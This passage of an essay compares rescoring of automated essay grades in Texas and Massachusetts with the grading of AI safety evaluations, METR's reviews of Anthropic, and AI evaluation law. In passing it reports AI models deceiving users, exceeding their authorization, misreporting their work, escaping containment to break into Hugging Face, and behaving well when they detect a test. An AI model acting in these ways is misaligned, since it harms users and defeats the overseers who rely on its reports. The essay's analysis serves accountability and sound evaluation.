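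This argument is strong against signing off marks in bulk, but much weaker against an academic who records their own mark before seeing the AI's. The adjudicator doesn't seem to have decided such a case. In the closest one, from July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The adjudicator found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over a detection tool. A university that openly uses AI can't make the same denial, so it will need records of what its markers did. Even if it lost the protection, the likely remedy would be a new mark from an academic, not from the adjudicator.

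### How rescoring works in Texas

Texas schools have asked people to check scores on a much larger scale. Since the 2022–23 school year, state law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). In 2024, students wrote about 15.8 million answers to open-ended questions, and the state had 21 days to grade and report them, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

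The Texas Education Agency has used a scoring engine since December 2023. The engine grades every English-language answer first. The agency then sends at least a quarter of those answers to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. Human scorers grade all answers on the Spanish tests.

An agency spokesperson said that grading everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading*). The extra cost would be about $1.30 to $1.70 for each of the roughly 12 million answers that only the engine graded in 2024.

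Students get little explanation of their scores. After the first test the engine graded, the Texas Education Agency offered districts further information only about essays that scored zero: how many were blank, how many the system had classed as unscorable, and how many contained text that earned no points. For spring tests, districts now also receive images of the essays, so a teacher can compare an essay with its score.

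In Texas, parents who doubt a score must ask their school district to request a rescore. A person then grades the answer again, and the Texas Education Agency never lowers a score as a result. Under the rules in the agency's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score doesn't rise. That is far more than the estimated cost of grading an answer by hand, although the fee may also cover administration and discourage speculative requests.

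Districts made 2,758 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The early growth may be smaller than it looks. Dallas alone reported requesting reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, which exceeds the statewide total, so the two counts evidently cover different things. The director of an organization that studies school accountability told Menchaca that superintendents had learned about the process from each other and from news coverage.

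Reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. A higher score can change a student's next school year, as Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) shows. One Dallas high school submitted 59 tests in 2025, and 22 came back higher. Seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in a class period for athletes. The principal doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 on a rescore themselves.

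Scores also determine the A-to-F ratings of schools and districts, and five consecutive failing grades for one school can lead to a state takeover of its district. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025) reports that the Arlington district submitted 4,370 rescoring requests on time in 2025, but a problem at the agency kept the new scores out of that year's ratings. Arlington then had to appeal the ratings themselves, saying that five of its schools deserved higher ones.

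A local television station reported that Arlington spent over $200,000 on rescoring requests. That total is close to $50 for every request, but the agency charges only for unsuccessful ones. Scores rose for 25% of the requests for younger students and 16% of those for high schoolers, so the final bill should have been between about $164,000 and $184,000. In 2026, districts across the state would owe about $2.6 million if the agency charged for every unsuccessful request.

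### What the success rate shows

About 21% of the rescoring requests in 2026 led to a higher score. This is not the engine's error rate, because people had graded some of those answers first and districts had chosen which ones to submit. Teachers are much more likely to request a review when a good writer gets a zero than when the score is what they expected.

Dividing the number of changed scores by all tests is also misleading, because most of the unchanged answers were never reviewed. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests, and fewer than 0.5% of the open answers changed score, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). But there were only about two rescoring requests for every 100 tests.

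Ordinary disagreement between graders could produce a success rate of about 20% even if the original scores were not too low on average. Suppose two competent graders give the same score to 60% of essays, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to give the higher score. A second grader would then raise the scores of 20% of essays and lower the scores of another 20%. Because Texas ignores the lower scores, the results would show only the increases.

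In 2025, 28% of requests had succeeded by late July, when the agency was still working through them. The rate fell to 21% in 2026, but that doesn't prove that grading improved. As districts submit more tests, they probably include more with little chance of a higher score. The agency had also started to rescore some borderline essays automatically, which may have removed some of the requests most likely to succeed.

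The third-grade results suggest a fault in how the engine or the human scorers graded that test. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted received higher scores. Careful selection can produce a high success rate, but ordinary disagreement over a borderline essay is a poor explanation for a 4-point increase. The agency therefore had good reason to check third-grade essays that nobody had questioned.

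Five districts had already sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based partly on the engine's scores, and 28 more joined them. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case in July 2025. Testing experts had testified for the state that the engine was valid and reliable, while the districts offered only testimony from administrators who found the results surprising. The court added that a successful rescore shows that two graders disagreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

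The court was correct about what a single rescore can prove, but its argument applies equally to the original score. If nobody can say which grader was right, a school rating shouldn't treat the original score as exact. The court didn't decide how accurate the engine was, because the case was about whether the education commissioner had acted outside the law. A dissenting judge would have let the districts seek more evidence first. The districts had asked for spreadsheets of rescoring requests and essay scores, broken down by school and type of student. The majority considered the request far too broad, but without such data outside experts could hardly have tested the districts' suspicion.

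### Whether the computer or people did worse

The engine had first graded 58% of the answers whose scores went up in 2026, and people had graded the other 42%, though people grade only about a quarter of all answers. These figures don't show that the engine caused most of the mistakes or that people make mistakes more often, because the state hasn't said who first graded the answers that districts asked about.

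The table applies three possible divisions to the 64,489 requests.

| Requested answers that the engine graded first | Engine scores that went up | Human scores that went up |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

If the requests were split between human-graded and engine-graded answers in the same proportion as the grading overall, human scores were about twice as likely to go up as engine scores. If half of the requests were for human-graded answers, engine scores were more likely to go up.

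Even the true division would not settle the question, because human scorers are given the harder answers to grade. The engine sends them answers it scores with low confidence, which are often on the border between two scores, and unusual answers, such as those with words that didn't appear in its training examples. A second reader is more likely to disagree with the first score on such answers, whether a person or the engine gave it. The effect may be smaller than it seems, because people also grade some answers chosen at random, as the Texas Education Agency notes in its study of the 2024 scoring.

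Those random answers allow a fair comparison because both the engine and a person scored each one. The agency could ask experienced graders to score a sample of them without seeing either result. It told one superintendent that the discrepancies "are not a function of automated scoring itself," but until it publishes results from a comparison like this, that statement is as hard to verify as the claim that the computer is to blame.

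### The 27,200 students in September

A month before the figure of 13,300 appeared, the agency announced that about 27,200 students would receive extra credit on the 2026 reading tests. That credit came from the agency's annual review of questions that call for a number, a word or a short phrase, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The engine had graded none of those answers. The 13,300 increases came from a separate review, which followed requests about longer written answers. Some students may have benefited from both reviews, so adding the figures could count them twice.

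In the annual review, experts look for answers that the original rules rejected but that deserve credit. For example, they might accept "ferst" for "first". Rejecting such answers is a familiar weakness of comparing answers with a stored key. Correcting these rejections helped about twice as many students as all the requests about longer answers.

The experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of about 1.7%. Nobody had to apply or pay, and no score went down. The agency also raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts without requiring an appeal. The Southwest district went from 79 points to 80, which moved it up to a B.

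### A scoring fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts also uses an automated grader for school essays, and in 2025 a technical fault gave about 1,400 of 750,000 essays the wrong score. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, when three essays seemed better than their scores. Two were off by one or two points. The third had received 0 out of 7, but the district's assistant superintendent thought it deserved a 6 (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025).

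The teacher could catch the fault in time because Massachusetts sends schools preliminary results and gives them a period to report discrepancies. The state's testing contractor investigated, rescored the affected essays and checked the distribution of scores in random batches of others. The state says it resolved the problem by early August. The fault affected students in 145 districts, and their families didn't need to know about it to get a corrected score. The state put the average at one or two students per district, which is hard to reconcile with 1,400 essays, or nearly ten per district.

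People also score 10% of the essays as a check on the automated grader. A random sample chosen after the fault occurred would have included about 140 of the affected essays, but 140 out of 75,000 would barely change the overall agreement between the grader and people. To catch a fault like this, someone has to look at the largest disagreements individually. The Lowell teacher did so with only three essays, knowing the students who wrote them.

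Massachusetts also accepts individual appeals. Under the *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, a superintendent can appeal to the state's education commissioner within 60 days of receiving a student's results, not counting the summer vacation. If the commissioner agrees to a review, two professional scorers grade the answer.

### Correction on request and correction for everyone

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also rescored reading test essays without a request when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law, House Bill 8, requires rescoring by hand, without a request, starting in the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The law also replaces STAAR by that year, so the requirement will mostly apply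 to STAAR's successor.

| Route | Who gets a second look | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| On request | Students whose district submits a request | Students whose district or parents don't notice a mistake, don't know about the process or won't risk the fee |
| Automatically, near a threshold | Students one point below the next level | Students farther below it, however large the mistake |
| For everyone, after someone finds a common fault | Every student the fault affected | Students with a one-off mistake, and everyone if nobody finds the fault |

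A review on request can correct a mistake that affects only one essay. It also lets someone who knows the student's work object, which no statistical check can do. But it favors students in districts with the staff to look for mistakes and the money to pay for failed requests. School ratings can then differ partly because one district asked for reviews and another didn't.

Automatic rescoring removes that advantage for students just below a threshold, where one point matters most. But like any review limited to borderline scores, it can miss the largest mistakes. Correcting everyone's score is fairest when the agency can find every affected answer, as it can after a software error or a missing entry in an answer key. The agency may have no similar way to find an essay in which an LLM judge overlooked a good argument.

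Successful requests can also be a sign of a fault that affects many more students. When 70% of the third-grade requests succeeded, Texas could have asked people to regrade a random sample of 1,000 third-grade essays that nobody had questioned. Even at $50 each, this would have cost $50,000. If many of those scores had also been too low, the agency would have had grounds to rescore every third-grade essay. It could also record how often the second grader would have given a lower score, while keeping its promise never to lower a student's score. That record would show whether the first scores were too harsh or the graders just disagreed.

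## Responsibility for scores about AI models

A student whose essay gets too low a score can object, and a teacher who knows the student may notice the mistake first. An AI model can't object, so whether anyone challenges its score depends on whom the score harms. A developer may lose customers or delay a release if a grader makes its model look worse than it is, so its engineers have a strong reason to look for the fault. But the developer gains when a grader makes the model look safer than it is, and the harm falls on users and the public, who rarely see the graded answers.

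### Which errors get found

Whether anyone challenges a fault in a grader can depend on what the test measures. Suppose a grader rejects some working programs because they print their results in an unexpected format. On a coding benchmark, this lowers the model's score, and the developer complains. In a test of whether the model can break into computer systems, the same fault makes the model look less dangerous, so it might go unchallenged.

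| Test | Fault in the grader | How the model looks | Who has a reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Rejects working programs | Less capable | The developer |
| Coding | Accepts incomplete programs | More capable | Competitors and customers |
| Hacking ability | Rejects attacks that work | Less dangerous | Users and the public |
| Hacking ability | Accepts attacks that fail | More dangerous | The developer |
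| Honesty | Overlooks deception | Safer | Users and the public |
| Honesty | Flags honest answers | Less safe | The developer |

Competitors provide some protection against inflated scores on public benchmarks, because they can run the same tasks and publish what they find. They can't do this with a private safety test of a model that nobody else has.

A developer can make a safety score less accurate without any dishonesty. Suppose a model deceives its user in 60 of 1,000 simulated tasks. The judge catches 40 of these, misses 20, and wrongly flags 20 honest answers. The errors cancel out, so it reports the correct total of 60. The engineers then reread only the 60 flagged transcripts, clear the 20 false alarms, and lower the published rate from 6% to 4%. Each correction is right, but the rate is now a third too low because the 20 missed deceptions are still uncounted.

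To find the missed cases, they would have to read transcripts that the judge had passed. A random sample of about 130 of those 940 transcripts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one missed deception. Reading that many isn't much work, but a good result doesn't prompt anyone to do it.

Developers do have some reasons to look for scoring errors that favor them. An unsafe model can cause them expensive trouble after release, and they need accurate scores to plan their own work. OpenAI's engineers looked for both coding tests that were too strict and tests that let incomplete repairs pass. But these reasons are weaker and less immediate than the pressure to meet a release date.

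### How scores affect a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on which dangerous capabilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI says in its article on SWE-Bench Pro that accurate measurement matters for decisions under this policy, and that a flawed evaluation can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use. A coding benchmark can therefore matter for safety even though nobody designed it as a safety test.

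A score can change a release without stopping it, as with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the model's development because internal evaluations had found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The company strengthened its protections against harmful use and released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a faulty grader had rejected many working attacks, weaker protections might have seemed sufficient.

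That fault is unlikely when a model gets everything right, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports with a score of 100% on ExploitBench. But a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage, so OpenAI would need other evidence to decide how strong the protections should be.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it fell short on keeping to what it was authorized to do and on reporting its work accurately to users. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the two evaluations.

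OpenAI gave up a planned product because of these results, so safety scores can override commercial plans. Outsiders still can't tell how large the difference between the two models was or whether the grader was equally accurate on both. If the grader was equally harsh on both, it ranked them correctly, but if it was better at spotting the new model's deceptions, it exaggerated the decline.

The decision is also little evidence of how often unsafe models pass. A developer can announce that it has shelved a model, but when a grader wrongly passes one, the release looks like any other.

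### What system cards disclose about grading

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and known risks. To evaluate a score in the card, a reader needs to know which model was the judge, what rubric it applied, how often it agreed with people in each direction, and whether the developer has corrected any results. OpenAI published the rubrics for HealthBench and compared its judge with physicians, so such disclosure is feasible. Testing a judge can also be inexpensive, because the software from Dev and colleagues is free and works with any judge and rubric.

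OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a change log, so readers can see what the company revised after publication. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. It also clarified how one of them, a honeypot test that tempts a model to misbehave, related to training and to an earlier security incident. In that incident, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

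This information affects how much the scores prove, because good behavior in the honeypot is weaker evidence about new situations if the developer trained the model on similar ones. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere. Customers who adopted the model in its first six days did so without these clarifications. The clarifications concern what the tests can prove, and different figures are needed to show how often the judge overlooked a failure.

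A system card can also contain an outside evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, includes a summary by METR. METR (2026) says its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. If the graders behind the 212 scores shared a fault, it could also affect METR's conclusion.

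### Should developers grade their own models?

For the TOEFL, ETS writes and scores the test, but each university decides what score to require. When an AI model is being considered for release, one developer can write the tasks and the rubric, supply the judge, run the evaluation, and set and change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among its changes. Its table of contents also includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so one of Anthropic's models reviewed the company's assessment of the dangers of its models. Such a review may catch contradictions, but readers have little reason to consider it independent.

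Critics of self-grading argue that a company with billions of dollars at stake will accept a favorable result more easily than an unfavorable one. The company also controls the evidence that could prove it wrong. METR encountered this problem with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on internal research evaluations and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion about risk but considered the evidence inadequate. METR (2026) found the survey particularly weak because its small sample, broad questions and framing meant that it revealed little about the overall risk.

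The critics also object that self-grading provides no forum in Bovens's sense. A safety team can question a score, but its members work for the company whose model they assess. Users can question the score publicly, but the company doesn't have to answer.

Developers reply that outsiders can't do the work alone. Evaluating an advanced model takes access to unreleased models and training records, and people who know how tests go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test. Publishing everything could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this case. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything, so it reasonably plans to give outside evaluators employee-like access and have them publish their reasoning. METR was the first to get this access, and Anthropic is also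 working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

These replies are good reasons for a developer to take part in grading, but not to make the final decision. Exam boards also keep their questions secret and employ the people who know those questions best, but they still let someone else reconsider a disputed mark.

Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. However, it discloses that AI companies give it model access and tokens (the units in which they charge for model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organization can hardly study advanced models without access from their developers.

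Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that accountants with similar ties could legally audit a company's books.

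Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most critical findings about Anthropic. Those findings are good evidence that METR will contradict a company it depends on for access, but they don't resolve the objection about authority.

### METR's November assessments of Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent about eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

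Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate partly on a composite of many benchmark scores and partly on other internal evidence. Since October 2025 the composite had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

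The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work might not have accelerated as much. Grading errors could also make the estimate overstate progress if newer models have become better at persuading LLM judges, or understate it if strict tests reject more of their correct answers.

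METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

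METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low in July. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra described this as a personal reading. On November 10, five days after METR's assessments appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

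A figure of 1.97, just below the threshold of two, is like an essay score just below a pass mark. Texas automatically regrades such essays. A developer benefits from staying below a safety threshold, so it has much less reason to ask for a second opinion. With a range as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, nobody could say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two, and the public report should have made that clear.

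METR's freedom to publish has varied between assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed to the terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers, with a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it |
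| Misalignment risks (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact any of it or veto publication |
| Research acceleration (November) | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic made no redactions in October, and METR did not change its conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

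METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic could also decline requests for information, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this, and also that Anthropic had offered a job to one of the assessors, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the assessor's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR recognized that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access.

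Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sound, but only Anthropic decided whether it was. When a company in the EU claims trade secrecy over an automated decision about a person, a court or data protection authority decides what the company must reveal. Nobody had that power over METR's evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

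### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most direct rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and document attempts to make the models misbehave. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also demand documents and evaluate models, either directly or through independent experts.

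A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise that their evaluations will be valid and reproducible. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report with at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Random samples can reveal undeserved passes, but in the earlier example, where the judge missed 20 deceptions in 1,000 transcripts, five random transcripts would include a missed deception only about 10% of the time. The AI Office would have to ask for many more to be likely to find one.

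Signatories must also involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code doesn't require developers to publish a judge's error rates.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing such a model, these companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

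SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This could cover a safety claim that rests on a faulty grader. But the prohibition excludes statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely trusted its grader might escape a penalty. The state attorney general, who enforces the act, could argue that relying on an untested grader wasn't reasonable. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident, so it would rarely cover a claim based on an inflated score for medical advice.

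New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have helped an auditor check a grader. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, but discovering that a grader has been too lenient doesn't count as one.

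A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Government testers could find a grading error by running their own evaluations, but the order doesn't require them to regrade the developer's results. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, but a pledge doesn't give users a right to a corrected score.

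Securities law applies to Anthropic because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the documents for a share offering, usually without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A wrong benchmark score could qualify if it was important enough to affect an investor's decision. A general claim that a model is low-risk is harder to challenge, because courts treat an honest opinion as misleading only if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Failing to mention that nobody had checked the automated judge might be such an omission. Any damages would go to investors rather than to people the model had harmed.

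An error in a grader can therefore sometimes lead to a penalty or a lawsuit, but none of these rules requires anyone to look for errors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every leading AI company host a permanent team of outside evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank regulators have powers of their own, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. A law could fix this by giving evaluators the right to stay and to choose what they examine.

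Such a law could also require them to regrade a random sample of answers from each safety test, including answers that the judge passed, and to publish how often the judge wrongly passed or wrongly failed an answer. Trade secrecy would be a poor reason to redact the result. Unlike Anthropic's training data, the fact that a judge missed 20 of 60 deceptions would be of very little use to a competitor.
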